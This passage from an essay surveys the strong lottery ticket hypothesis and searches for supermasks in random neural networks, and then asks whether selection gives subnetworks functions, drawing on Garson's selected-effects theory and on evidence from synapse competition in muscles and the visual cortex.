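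Ten extra weights multiply the number of subsets by 1,024 and cut the typical error by a factor of very roughly a thousand. Turned around, the number of weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Pensia and colleagues rely on a theorem that George Lueker published in 1998. For n random numbers x₁ to xₙ drawn evenly between −1 and 1, every target w between −0.5 and 0.5 has, with high probability, a subset S for which

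|w − sum of the xᵢ in S| ≤ ε, provided that n ≥ C log(1/ε)

Here ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. The theorem holds even though the subsets overlap and so are not independent.

A network can compute a subset sum if we put a layer of extra neurons between an input and the neuron it feeds. Each path through the extra layer multiplies the input by two random weights, and the receiving neuron adds up the results. If we cut some of the paths, the input is multiplied by the sum of the weight products along the remaining ones. Because a ReLU neuron blocks negative values, one group of paths handles positive inputs and another negative ones. The random network has to be twice as deep as the target because of these extra layers. Pensia and colleagues reuse the same random weights for many target weights, which lets them approximate a network of width d and depth l with a random one that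 is wider only by a factor proportional to log(dl), for a fixed level of error.

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a logarithmic bound. They draw the random weights from a distribution with many small values and build each target weight from smaller and smaller pieces, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters and eighths. For a ten-layer target with 100 neurons per layer and an error of at most 0.01, they calculate that their method needs at most 630 random neurons for each target weight, while the method of Malach and colleagues would need up to 2 × 10¹⁵.

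*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) first extended the proof to attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each item in a sequence draws on the others. Attention multiplies the items by two grids of weights, the query and key matrices, and compares the results. Pruning one random matrix cannot, in general, approximate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry either keeps its random value or becomes zero. But the comparison depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. Each entry of that product is a sum over many pairs of weights, so a mask can determine which pairs are included, and the subset-sum argument applies without additional layers. The paper also extends the result to whole Transformers, but only those without normalization layers, which rescale signals between steps. Today's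 language models generally have these layers.

### Where the information comes from

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers every target network of the given size at once. The same random network therefore contains a subnetwork close to a good digit reader, if one of that size exists, and another close to a network that gets every digit wrong. It also contains subnetworks for tasks nobody has thought of. The good subnetwork was there at the start, but so were an immense number of bad ones, and nothing in the random weights favours the good one.

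Pensia and colleagues also prove that, at least for shallow networks, no random network can work with many fewer weights than their method uses. They show this by counting masks. Each distinguishable target needs a different mask, and a target with d² weights, each specified to within ε, takes about d² log(1/ε) bits to describe. A mask must therefore have about that many entries, and so carry as much information as the trained weights it replaces. For very simple networks with on-off weights, Orseau and colleagues remark that "Pruning is as hard as learning."

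Pensia and colleagues trained a digit-reading network with 397,000 weights to 97.19% accuracy. They then allotted about 21 random numbers to each weight and had a computer search for the subset whose sum was closest to that weight. Most of the sums came well within 0.01 of the trained weights, and the network rebuilt from them was exactly as accurate as the original. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. It also used the trained weights as targets, so the network had to be trained in the ordinary way first.

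Finding a good subnetwork is harder without a target to copy. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every dataset. Practical methods therefore have to rely on heuristics such as edge-popup, which are not guaranteed to find the best mask.

Malach and colleagues also consider masks that can remove only whole neurons. In the ten-weight network, this would leave four options (keep both middle neurons, either one, or neither) instead of 1,024. For networks with one middle layer, they prove that such pruning is about as powerful as leaving the middle neurons random and training only the last layer. Networks trained that way cannot efficiently imitate even some single ReLU neurons. The power of supermasks thus comes from cutting individual connections. This changes what each neuron responds to,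 so a supermask builds useful neurons out of random connections rather than only keeping neurons that were already useful.

### Better searches

Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, consider it settled that strong tickets exist and say the remaining problem is how to find them. They attribute much of the difficulty with edge-popup to the share of weights it keeps in each layer, which the user must set in advance. Edge-popup's accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on those settings.

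Their solution gives each layer a second set of scores, equal in number to its weights but attached to no connections. In the basic version, the algorithm ranks both sets together and keeps the top half. Any number of the scores it keeps can be these blank ones, so a layer may keep all of its weights, none of them or anything in between. When the team froze the blank scores at their random starting values, accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 79.9%, so the improvement does not come from having extra trainable numbers.

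At 90% sparsity (the share of weights removed), double-scoring had an accuracy of 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup's 77.7%. It reached 82.7% when 90% was the requested sparsity, but it had removed only 81.3% of the weights. Its main benefit seems to be reliability, since the user no longer has to find a good setting for every layer.

*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaces the ranking with a gate on every weight. During the search, each gate multiplies its weight by a number between zero and one that depends on an adjustable value plus random noise. Gradient descent can change that value smoothly, and an added penalty discourages open gates. The noise sometimes reopens a closed gate, so the search can undo an early mistake. At the end, each gate becomes fully open or fully closed.

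On CIFAR-10, this method found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was 88% accurate with 90.5% of the weights removed. Edge-popup had needed half the weights for the same accuracy. The method also works on image Transformers. A random Swin-T with half its weights removed reached 80% accuracy, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained one. A larger model, ViT-base, reached 76% with 90% of its weights removed. Researchers have now found strong tickets in several kinds of network, but on harder tasks they tend to be much less accurate than fully trained networks.

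### Breeding masks

All of these searches use gradient descent, which calculates how each connection would affect the loss and adjusts its score or gate accordingly. Natural selection works without this calculation. In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) evolve masks without gradients.

The algorithm starts with 100 random masks for one random network. In each generation, about 30% of the masks become parents, and each is paired with a partner from the most accurate 30%. Each pair's offspring combine entries from both parents. About 10% of the masks also produce a copy with one entry flipped, and the algorithm adds some new random masks. It then tests all the masks and keeps the 100 most accurate, preferring the mask that keeps fewer weights when two are equally accurate.

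The test problems were small. One was to separate two crescents of points. On the largest of four networks, the bred masks averaged close to 100% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. On the smallest, which had 80 weights, they were about nine percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. On a harder problem with two overlapping rings, the best average accuracy was 91.6%. Selecting for accuracy worked less well as the number of classes grew, though the algorithm can select for low loss instead.

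In one run on the rings, the network had 300 weights and therefore 2^300 possible masks. The best mask in the first generation got less than 65% of the points right, where guessing would get 50%. After about 100 generations, the best mask got about 91% right. The starting population contained no good mask, so repeated selection reached one by accumulating small improvements over many generations.

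This is selection in the full biological sense, with copying, variation and survival according to performance. A mask is in the final population because its ancestors classified points well. But the program is copying masks, which are lists of ones and zeros, and testing each one separately on the same frozen weights. Ordinary training has a single network, with no population of masks and no step that copies them.

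### From what is possible to what training does

Orseau and colleagues suggest that their proof supports the idea that gradient descent works largely by pruning, driving unneeded weights to zero and so revealing a subnetwork that was already there. The proof makes this possible but is only weak evidence that it happens, because it shows that a suitable mask exists but doesn't show whether gradient descent on the weights would find it. All the searches above freeze the weights and change only the mask, whereas ordinary training changes the weights and leaves the mask fixed.

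Training also does not need a subnetwork that already works. Christopherson and colleagues measured the accuracy of masks from several methods on the random weights, then trained the surviving weights. Masks from two older methods, SNIP and GraSP, started at about chance but exceeded 83% after training. The double-scoring masks started at about 82% and finished between 83% and 84%. Starting with a subnetwork that already worked made almost no difference to the final accuracy, so good performance after training is not evidence that such a subnetwork existed beforehand.

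## How selection can give a thing a function

Even if training selects some circuits over others, we would still need a reason to conclude that a selected circuit is for detecting edges, in the way that a heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers of biology have a theory that connects selection with function, but most versions cover only copies of earlier things and what those copies produce. Training does not copy a network's weights. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a version that does not require copying.

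### What a theory of function should explain

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, names three features of functions that a theory should account for. One is the difference between functions and lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and hold up their glasses, but only helping people breathe is a function.

A theory of function should also account for how biologists use functions to explain why a thing exists. When Tim Caro and colleagues argued that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras are striped. This is puzzling because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects do not bring about their own causes.

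Finally, a theory of function should allow for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function even though it cannot perform it. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason. Garson uses the word to mean only that a thing can fail to do what it is for, not that values or ethics are involved.

### Selected effects

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander independently proposed the selected-effects theory in the early 1980s. On this theory, a thing's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured earlier things of its kind. In the zebra case, some past zebras had stripes and others did not. Flies tended to avoid the striped ones, which therefore left more offspring, and this is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. The effects of earlier stripes explain the present ones, so no effect has to come before its cause. Stripes also entertain people on safari, but that is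 an accidental effect because it did not help stripes spread. Stripes that fail to deter flies still have the function of deterring them, because a thing's function depends on its history.

Neander defines a function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did to raise the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, provided that this caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness counts both an organism's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, gives the example of a worker bee's stinger, which has the function of defending the hive although it does not generally help the worker to have offspring.

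Millikan's definition is more general. As Roloff explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), it relies on a broad notion of copying. One thing is a copy of another if it resembles the other in some respect because of the other, and would have been different if the other had been different in that respect. A photocopy meets this test. A child's left arm does not, because parents who had both lost their left arms in childhood would still have a child with two. Genes do meet it, and hearts qualify indirectly because copied genes build them. Suppose that an item belongs to a family of this kind, whose members share a character C. The item has F as a function if three things are true:

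1. Some of its ancestors did F.
2. Among those ancestors and other things that lacked C, having C went together with doing F, in part because C caused F.
3. This correlation helps to explain why the item exists.

The comparison with things that lacked C excludes side effects. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, point out that offspring inherit the red colour of heart muscle as reliably as its ability to pump. If every inherited effect were a function, redness would be one. They direct this objection only at simple versions of the theory, and Millikan's definition avoids it. The genes for hearts with a certain structure spread because those hearts pumped better than hearts without it, not because they were red.

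### The leaking hose

Larry Wright had earlier tried to define function without mentioning selection. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's account is too loose. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) retells the best-known counterexample. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas, and whenever a scientist tries to mend it, the gas knocks the scientist out. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, so in Wright's account, knocking them out is its function. Similarly, a stick floating down a stream may become pinned against a rock and stay there because of the backwash it creates. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from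 letting go. Wright's amended account requires the consequence to be some kind of benefit.

Millikan and Neander answer that the leak was not selected. The leaky hose did not outlast or out-reproduce any sound hose by knocking out scientists. A thing is selected only if it has rivals that lack the relevant effect and do worse as a result.

This matters for neural networks because they easily meet Wright's conditions. In the ten-weight example, gradient descent raised the weight from A to the output because a larger weight would reduce the error. If a weight had a function whenever its effects explained its present value, nearly every weight in every trained network would have one, and we would not need to ask whether training selects anything.

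### Dropping the requirement of copying

Garson's generalized selected-effects theory keeps the requirement of selection but not that of copying. A trait has an activity as its function if two conditions hold:

- In the past, the activity contributed to the trait's differential reproduction (things with the trait multiplied more than their rivals) or to its differential retention (they lasted longer).
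- This took place within a population.

Anything with a function in the traditional theory has the same function in Garson's generalized theory. That theory also allows functions for things that last or disappear without multiplying, such as the connections between nerve cells.

*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) describes an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so comes to use the piercing one. Millikan would say that each cry is a copy of an earlier one. Garson thinks it more natural to say that the infant has kept one disposition and lost another. On either description, all three features of functions are present. The infant cries piercingly because doing so brings the father. If the cry also wakes the neighbours, that is an accident. If a sore throat prevents the infant from producing the piercing cry, the disposition fails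 to do what it is for.

Garson's main argument is that the case for the traditional theory supports the generalized one equally well:

1. The reason to accept the selected-effects theory is that it accounts for the three features of functions.
2. Differential retention accounts for them just as well as differential reproduction does.
3. Anyone who accepts the theory for this reason should therefore stop requiring copying.

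Garson's argument is from parity of reasoning rather than analogy, so learning and the loss of nerve connections need to resemble natural selection only in the respects that explain the three features. The same should apply to training, which could differ from evolution in many ways and still give things functions.

Garson's argument is addressed to people who already accept the selected-effects theory. Garson concedes that someone might accept it for a different reason, such as that biologists who call something a function simply mean that it evolved by natural selection. That would be a reason to keep the requirement of copying. Garson replies that Millikan, Neander and others defended their theories by appealing to the three features, and that philosophers dispute whether biologists use the word in that way.

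Roloff disputes the second premise. Roloff argues that differential reproduction can explain how a trait spread, and so why individuals today have it and not some alternative, while differential retention explains only why a particular individual is still around. An individual that lasts also keeps nearly all its properties, so the process selects the whole individual and not a trait. Roloff concludes that functions gained by lasting are at best borderline cases.

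These differences are real, but they do not seem to make the premise false. Asking why a thing is still here is also asking why it exists, and its effects can be part of the answer. Roloff shows how to adapt Millikan's definition by replacing ancestors with earlier stages of the same individual. Comparing the individual with its rivals can then identify which of its many effects made it last, just as it identifies pumping in the case of hearts.

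Retention does explain less than reproduction in another respect. Bourrat points out that without multiplication, a useful variant cannot spread and be improved further, so this kind of selection is extremely unlikely to produce anything as complex as an eye. In the experiment with bred masks, for example, if the program had only discarded masks from the first generation, without copying or varying any, it could never have done better than the best of them. Retention may therefore explain why a good subnetwork is still there, but not how it became so good.

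### Rocks on a beach

The generalized theory may give functions to far too many things. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, imagines rocks of varying hardness on a beach. Waves turn the softer ones into sand sooner, so hardness helps a rock to last, but it has no function. Kingsbury calls this one-shot sorting and distinguishes it from selection, which requires repeated cycles of copying. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and harder rocks had more offspring, hardness could have a function.

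Boorse's hose example raises a problem here too. Suppose a laboratory has ten hoses, some sound and some leaky, and the scientists replace every hose they can get near. The leaky hoses will outlast the sound ones because they leak. This case includes rivals that did worse, and it lacks only copying.

Tim Lewens, whose argument Garson reports, argued more pessimistically that whatever makes us think natural selection creates functions also applies to sorting, and that looking for a principled line between real and apparent functions is a waste of time. In sorting, as Lewens defines it, items vary in their ability to survive some test but do not reproduce, as when currents move small pebbles to one end of a beach and leave large ones elsewhere. This turns the parity argument against the theory, because if retention is as good as reproduction, and sorting is a form of retention, then either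 pebbles have functions or the theory does not explain what functions are.

Requiring copying would not solve the problem. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can multiply at different rates and pass on their features. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps, and smooth bearings fall in more often. Neither the crystals nor the smoothness of the bearings seems to have a function, so the traditional theory also needs a further restriction.

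Garson argues that selection takes place within a population, where each member affects the others' chances of lasting or reproducing. Being close together is not enough. How fast one rock on a beach wears away makes no difference to the other rocks, so they are a mere collection and have no functions. The same is true of the pebbles, the crystals, the ball bearings and presumably the ten hoses.

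The restriction has a drawback, which Garson acknowledges. Richard Lewontin counted it as natural selection when one of two bacterial strains in a test tube with unlimited food divides faster than the other. But the strains do not affect each other, so by Garson's standard they are not one population, and the faster division does not acquire a function this way.

### Linkage

Neander gave a counterexample to the restriction. Suppose the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together, so that the harder ones help wear down the softer ones. The rocks now affect one another's chances of lasting, but their hardness still has no function.

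In reply, Garson borrowed a measure called linkage from John Matthewson. In a true population, each member affects many of the others and not just its neighbours. To measure linkage, we count the pairs whose members affect each other and divide by the number of possible pairs:

linkage = interacting pairs ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of members. Garson's example is a flat pyramid of ten rocks, with four in the bottom row, then three, two and one. Six pairs of rocks touch within rows and 12 touch between rows, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, and the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. When several nerve endings compete for one muscle fibre and only one can stay connected, the success of any one means the failure of all the others, so linkage is close to 1.

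Garson suggests that a group might count as a population only if its linkage is well above 0.5, but admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to treat being a population as a matter of degree, so the piled rocks would have functions only to a very low degree.

The threshold turns out to be worse than arbitrary. Roloff points out that in a pile of three rocks, each touches both of the others, which gives the highest possible linkage. The same calculation for pyramids of other sizes shows how much depends on the number of rocks:

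| Rocks in the pyramid | Touching pairs | Possible pairs | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 30 | 105 | 0.29 |
| 55 | 135 | 1,485 | 0.09 |

The rocks rub together in the same way in every pile, yet with a threshold of 0.5, hardness could have a function in a pile of six but not in a pile of ten. Raising the threshold does not help, because three rocks pass any threshold that a real population could pass. Treating functions as a matter of degree does not help either, because the three rocks would then have functions to the fullest degree.

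Linkage also depends on where we draw the boundary of the group. A referee pointed out to Garson that a brain region with 250,000 neurons, each in contact with 10,000 others, has a linkage of only about 0.08, far below that of the ten rocks. Garson replied that the relevant population is the much smaller group of nerve endings that compete for the same target. That is reasonable, but competition for a target then makes the endings a population, and the high linkage follows from that competition.

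### Shared resources

Other critics described large groups of rocks with high linkage. Brandon Conley's example is a machine that shakes rocks until they grind one another down, and Peter Schulte's is rocks that collide as they roll down a mountain. Garson conceded in 2024 that linkage does not exclude such cases and changed his definition of a population.

The change builds on Schulte's suggestion that members of a population must compete. When two mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one harms the other's chances by doing what improves its own. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one is not competing with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and even wears down a little. Garson thought this account was close but not quite right. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms others in the course of helping itself, but the fouling is not competition. In Garson's view,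 competitors must draw on the same supply.

In the revised theory, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. One individual's use of the resource affects whether the others can use it. This effect can be helpful, as when animals cooperate to keep another species away from a pool. Rocks in a tumbler share no resource in this sense, so their hardness has no function.

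This works better than linkage, though it may still be too broad. In a saturated solution, large crystals can grow while small ones of the same substance dissolve, because they all exchange material with the same liquid. The crystals are of one type, they draw on a common supply, and the larger ones last longer, but it would be odd to say that their size has a function.

Setting the boundaries of the competing group also remains a problem. Roloff, writing before the revision, objected that two competing neurons also compete, less directly, with the neurons of rival animals, and that predators and prey affect each other's survival as strongly as members of one species do. Requiring individuals to be of the same type excludes the predators and prey, but not the neurons of rival animals if those animals eat the same food. A theory of this kind needs a way to tell which rivals explain why a thing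 is still there.

Bourrat thinks that searching for the right kind of population is a mistake. Biologists define a population in several ways, including as the members of a species in a certain area, and Bourrat accuses Garson of picking the convenient definition. Bourrat would accept that sorted rocks have functions and call those functions uninteresting. Garson replies that anyone who defines a population by area has to choose the area, whereas whether individuals affect one another is a fact about the world. Garson also argues that a definition of function should roughly fit what biologists say, and biologists do not think something has gone wrong with a rock when it erodes.

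Garson's position is stronger than Bourrat's if functions must allow for malfunction. If Bourrat is right, it is easier to show that parts of a trained network have functions, because the parts need not form a population. But that finding would also be less significant, since pebbles on a beach would have functions in the same sense.

### Is selection the right place to look?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject all selected-effects theories, including Garson's. They describe natural selection as a passive filter, which lets some traits through and blocks others but does none of the physical work that keeps an organism alive. They argue that a trait must already benefit the organism before selection can favour it, so its function lies in that benefit and not in the selection that follows. They also repeat two older objections. William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before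 Darwin, without knowing anything about natural selection. And if a mutation gave an animal a useful new organ, selected-effects theories imply that the organ would have no function until selection had acted on the animal's descendants.

A defender of the theory can agree that the benefit comes first. The disagreement is about what turns a useful effect into a function, and a new organ that happens to help its owner looks like luck. Harvey could recognize the heart's function without knowing what made it a function, just as people could recognize water before they knew it was H₂O. Garson also accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" more loosely, for whatever a part currently does, but a part can't malfunction in that sense. García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead tie function to the work an organism does to resist decay. A circuit in a trained network does no such work, so their approach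 is unlikely to give it a function.

Two other challenges accept the theory's basic idea but question whether it fits the way natural selection operates. Kingsbury (2023) replies to both in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*. Matthewson observes that selection comes in degrees, whereas we usually think that a thing either has a function or does not. Selection for hairy nostrils, for instance, has been much weaker than selection for the cell channel that fails in people with cystic fibrosis. Kingsbury answers that any amount of selection is enough. Noses still do not have the function of holding up glasses, because there were no noseless people who had fewer children as a result of being unable to wear them. The same answer would not work for linkage, because if any amount of linkage were enough to make a population, even the largest pile of rocks rubbing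 against each other would be one.

Christie, Brusse and colleagues object that the selected-effects theory considers only the times when a trait was useful. Dark colouring hid peppered moths from birds while soot blackened the trees, but made them easier to see when the trees were pale. A full explanation of why dark moths exist today would include how their ancestors survived the bad periods. Kingsbury agrees that the selected-effects explanation is partial but denies that this makes it false. Similarly, a subnetwork might be useful at one stage of training and useless at another. Its function would then come from the stage when its usefulness kept it in place.

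### The argument applied to subnetworks

If the generalized theory is broadly right, things with the right selection history have functions. A set of subnetworks would have that history if four conditions held:

1. The subnetworks vary before training acts on them.
2. Training retains some of them over others.
3. They form a population.
4. Training retains the ones it does because of what they do.

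If all four hold, the retained subnetworks have functions.

Each condition excludes something that should not count as having a function. A single leaking hose has no variants and outlasts nothing. Scattered rocks vary, and some outlast others, but they do not form a population. The redness of hearts fails the last condition because hearts persist for a different reason. For the third condition, it makes sense to use Garson's revised definition and ask whether subnetworks draw on a common resource. Linkage can still measure how widely subnetworks affect one another, as long as no particular value is required for them to count as a population.

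The masks that Schönberger and colleagues bred show what it would take to meet all four. The masks varied from the start, and the program kept the most accurate. Each generation had a fixed number of places, so each mask that took one left fewer for the others. This makes the places a shared resource and puts linkage close to 1. By the theory's standards, a surviving mask's function is to classify points. In ordinary training, it is much less clear what the rivals are, what they would compete for, or what it would mean for one of them to be lost, since gradient descent removes no connections.

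The argument's starting point can also be questioned, because Garson offers the theory as an account of biological functions, and this argument extends it to software. If training failed to meet one of the four conditions, the argument would fail, but subnetworks might still have functions of another kind, because the conditions are meant to be sufficient for having a function, not necessary. Millikan, for example, thinks a new thing can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it.

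## Selection within a lifetime: synapses and antibodies

Literate people have a brain region, the visual word form area, that responds strongly to words spelled by the rules of their own language. Neuroscientists tend to say that its function is to help people recognize written words. Evolution is unlikely to have selected it for that, because writing is too recent. Garson argues that such new functions can arise when connections in the brain undergo selection during a single life. Antibodies also undergo selection within a lifetime, and biologists understand that process much better.

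### One axon per muscle fibre

Neurons pass signals to other cells at junctions called synapses. A motor neuron, which makes muscles contract, has a long fibre called an axon, whose branches form synapses on many muscle fibres. In rats, each muscle fibre starts out with synapses from several motor neurons but soon after birth has input from only one, according to *Adult Rat Motor Neurons Do Not Re-Establish Electrical Coupling during Axonal Regeneration*.

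*Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* (Robinson, 2012) lists three explanations for the loss. Muscle fibres might shed all but one axon at random. Properties of the neuron and the muscle might determine in advance which axon stays. Or the axons might compete, with one causing the other to withdraw.

Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested the third explanation in a neck muscle of living mice. About half the fibres in this muscle have more than one axon a week after birth, but fewer than one in a thousand do at two weeks. If an axon withdraws because of a rival, removing the rival should save it. The other two explanations give no reason to expect that.

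The axons contained fluorescent proteins that made them visible under a microscope. At 14 junctions with two axons, Turney and Lichtman destroyed the stronger axon's branch with a laser. The weaker axon had covered 12% of the junction on average and never more than half. None of the 14 weaker axons had withdrawn when they looked again, in most cases a day later. Of the 13 they examined after a full day, 12 had spread over the whole junction and the other covered 75% of it.

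Axons with the smaller share of a junction normally leave about twice as often as those with the larger share, so each has roughly a one in three chance of staying. The chance that all 14 would stay is (1/3)¹⁴, or about 1 in 5 million, which is close to the figure that Turney and Lichtman give. This calculation overstates the evidence, because junctions take several days to lose their extra axons and some of the 14 might not have left yet. The rapid takeover is better evidence, as is a second experiment at 18 junctions where the losing axon had already let go but was still visible nearby. After the laser destroyed the winning axon, ten of the losing axons grew back.

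These results show that the fate of one axon depends on the other, which Garson's theory requires of a population, but not that the winner did anything better than the loser. Turney and Lichtman suggest that axons withdraw from individual sites within the junction at random, and that the axon with the most contacts nearby usually fills the gap. In one of hundreds of attempts, they saw this order of events without any laser damage. The losing axon left first, leaving its sites empty, and the other axon grew into them by the next day.

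In a simpler version of this model, we can calculate each axon's chance of winning. Suppose axon A has seven of a junction's ten sites and axon B has three. At each step, a random site falls vacant, and a branch from one of the other nine sites, also picked at random, fills it. Eventually one axon has all ten sites, and the chance that it is A is exactly 7 in 10. Evolutionary biologists call this drift. The axons compete for space and one loses all its sites, but on Garson's theory the winner gains no function, because nothing it did explains its success.

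Real axons do seem to win partly because of what they do. *Presynaptic Membrane Receptors Modulate ACh Release, Axonal Competition and Synapse Elimination* reports that the less active nerve endings disappear. Timing also matters. In the rat paper's experiments on adult animals whose muscles were losing surplus connections, stimulating the competing axons in unison slowed the loss, while the same amount of stimulation delivered out of step sped it up. An axon therefore gains an advantage by making the muscle respond when its rivals are silent.

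### Closing one eye or both

*The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) describes experiments that Wiesel and David Hubel began in the early 1960s. They sewed one eye of each newborn kitten shut for its first three months. When they reopened the eye, the kitten could not see with it. Most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

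Closing both eyes did not cut the cortex off from both, as it should have if unused connections waste away. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* summarizes the results, and the table adds Garson's figure for normal cats.

| Kitten's early experience | Cells in the visual cortex |
|---|---|
| Both eyes open | About 80% respond to both eyes |
| One eye closed | Over 98% do not respond to the closed eye |
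| Both eyes closed | More than half respond to both eyes |
| One eye covered, then the other, in alternation | Nearly all respond to one eye only |

A closed eye loses its connections only if the other eye is open, from which Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the two eyes' inputs compete.

Ray Guillery tested this more precisely in experiments that Wiesel also describes. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus, where the cells serving a closed eye shrink. But cells serving the edge of the visual field, which only one eye can see, stayed at their normal size even when that eye was closed. Guillery then destroyed a small patch of the retina in a kitten's open eye, leaving some of the closed eye's cells without a rival. Those cells also stayed at their normal size, while the cells around them, which had lost the same input but still had active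 rivals, shrank.

Disuse alone has some effect. After many months with both eyes closed, a considerable share of cells in a monkey's cortex respond weakly or not at all. In monkeys that spent only their first four weeks this way, the cells responded briskly, but very few responded to both eyes. Cells that respond to both eyes are also rare in animals with a squint, whose eyes both work but point in different directions. Wiesel suggests that an input survives if the receiving cell is firing while that input is active. When both eyes look at the same thing, each eye's signals arrive while the other's are making the cell fire, so both inputs survive, but inputs that are rarely active together compete.

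The outcome can also change. Blakemore, Van Sluyters and Movshon (1976), in *Synaptic Competition in the Kitten's Visual Cortex*, opened the closed eye and closed the other. In kittens four weeks old, more than half the cells switched to the newly opened eye within three days, and nearly all had switched within nine days. In kittens 14 weeks old, the eye that had been open first was still dominant nine weeks later.

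*Against cortical reorganisation*, a 2023 critique, questions whether one eye ever takes over the other's territory. It points out that most cells in this part of the cortex receive input from both eyes to begin with, so if a cell responds only to the left eye after the right has been shut, its connections from the left eye may just have become more effective. Researchers who followed individual cells in mice saw the cells' preference shift towards the open eye, then back once the other eye reopened.

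The critique is a fair reading of the electrical recordings, but there is also anatomical evidence. In normal monkeys, axon endings from the two eyes form alternating bands of equal width in the cortex. Wiesel and colleagues found that closing one eye narrowed its bands and widened the other eye's. Garson reports that Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker traced single axons in kittens and found that those serving the closed eye were shorter and had fewer branches within a week, so some connections do disappear. Others may only weaken, and it is unclear whether that counts as selection on Garson's theory, because a weakened synapse has not been lost.

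Researchers are also unsure what the inputs compete for. One candidate is a neurotrophic factor, a substance that the receiving cell makes and that synapses need to survive. In support, Garson cites findings that the separate bands for the two eyes did not form when experimenters supplied extra amounts of the factor, and that the inputs from both eyes decayed when they removed it. The factor would then be a shared resource of the kind Garson's revised theory requires. But the winners may instead act on the losers directly. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells*, a 2025 review, discusses hypothetical "punishment signals" that pass from stronger synapses to weaker ones. If such signals alone determined which synapses survived, synapses would be more like rocks that grind one another down, unless we count space on the receiving cell as the resource.

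### Surplus and elimination

In 1976 Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin proposed a general theory that learning works by eliminating synapses. Neurons first form a large surplus of synapses, in a partly random pattern that does not depend on their activity. The neurons' activity then determines which synapses remain. Changeux later wrote that to learn is "to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus."

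They drew on J. Z. Young's work on learning in octopuses and their relatives. In Young's model, an animal's synapses at first produce various actions at random. When an action succeeds, the resulting signal strengthens the synapse that produced it and weakens the synapses that produce contrary actions.

The development of the visual cortex fits the two stages fairly well. In monkey fetuses, axons serving the two eyes at first overlap completely, then begin to separate into bands shortly before birth. In a young kitten, a single axon branches across an area that will later include several bands. In an adult cat, such an axon has dense clusters of branches, and the other eye's axons end in the gaps between them. Monkeys don't need vision for this separation, since Wiesel found the same bands in one raised in the dark. Spontaneous firing in the relay may be enough.

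The early pattern may be less random than the theory implies. According to *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, a 2025 review, when the eyes first open, the cortex responds almost entirely to the eye on the opposite side of the head, and that eye's connections mature largely without vision. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Blakemore and colleagues, who had no doubt that most cells in very young kittens already had input from both eyes. If the review is right, one eye starts with an advantage. Selection can still take place, but that advantage would explain part of the result.

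Dale Purves and colleagues raised a different objection. The number of synapses in the human brain rises between birth and puberty, whereas a surplus followed by elimination should make it fall. Garson replies, as the theory's supporters do, that the two stages repeat at different times in different regions, so growth in later rounds can outweigh the losses. This answers the objection, but it also means that no total count could refute the theory. The evidence has to come from following particular synapses, as Turney and Lichtman did.

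Whole neurons go through something similar, and large numbers die before birth or hatching. If experimenters graft an extra limb onto an embryo, more motor neurons survive, and if they remove a limb, fewer do. In chicks, a small number of neurons connect to the wrong eye, and 80% to 90% of those die. Again the neurons seem to compete for substances their targets make. However, some researchers think the limit is the number of places on the target, and others think successful neurons kill unsuccessful ones with a chemical signal.

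### Edelman's neuronal groups

Gerald Edelman worked in immunology before turning to the brain, and favoured the theory that antibodies arise by selection. *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) starts from the fact that individual brains differ in their fine wiring far more than any engineered machine could tolerate. Edelman takes this variation to be the raw material for selection, whereas those who see the brain as a kind of computer would consider it a nuisance.

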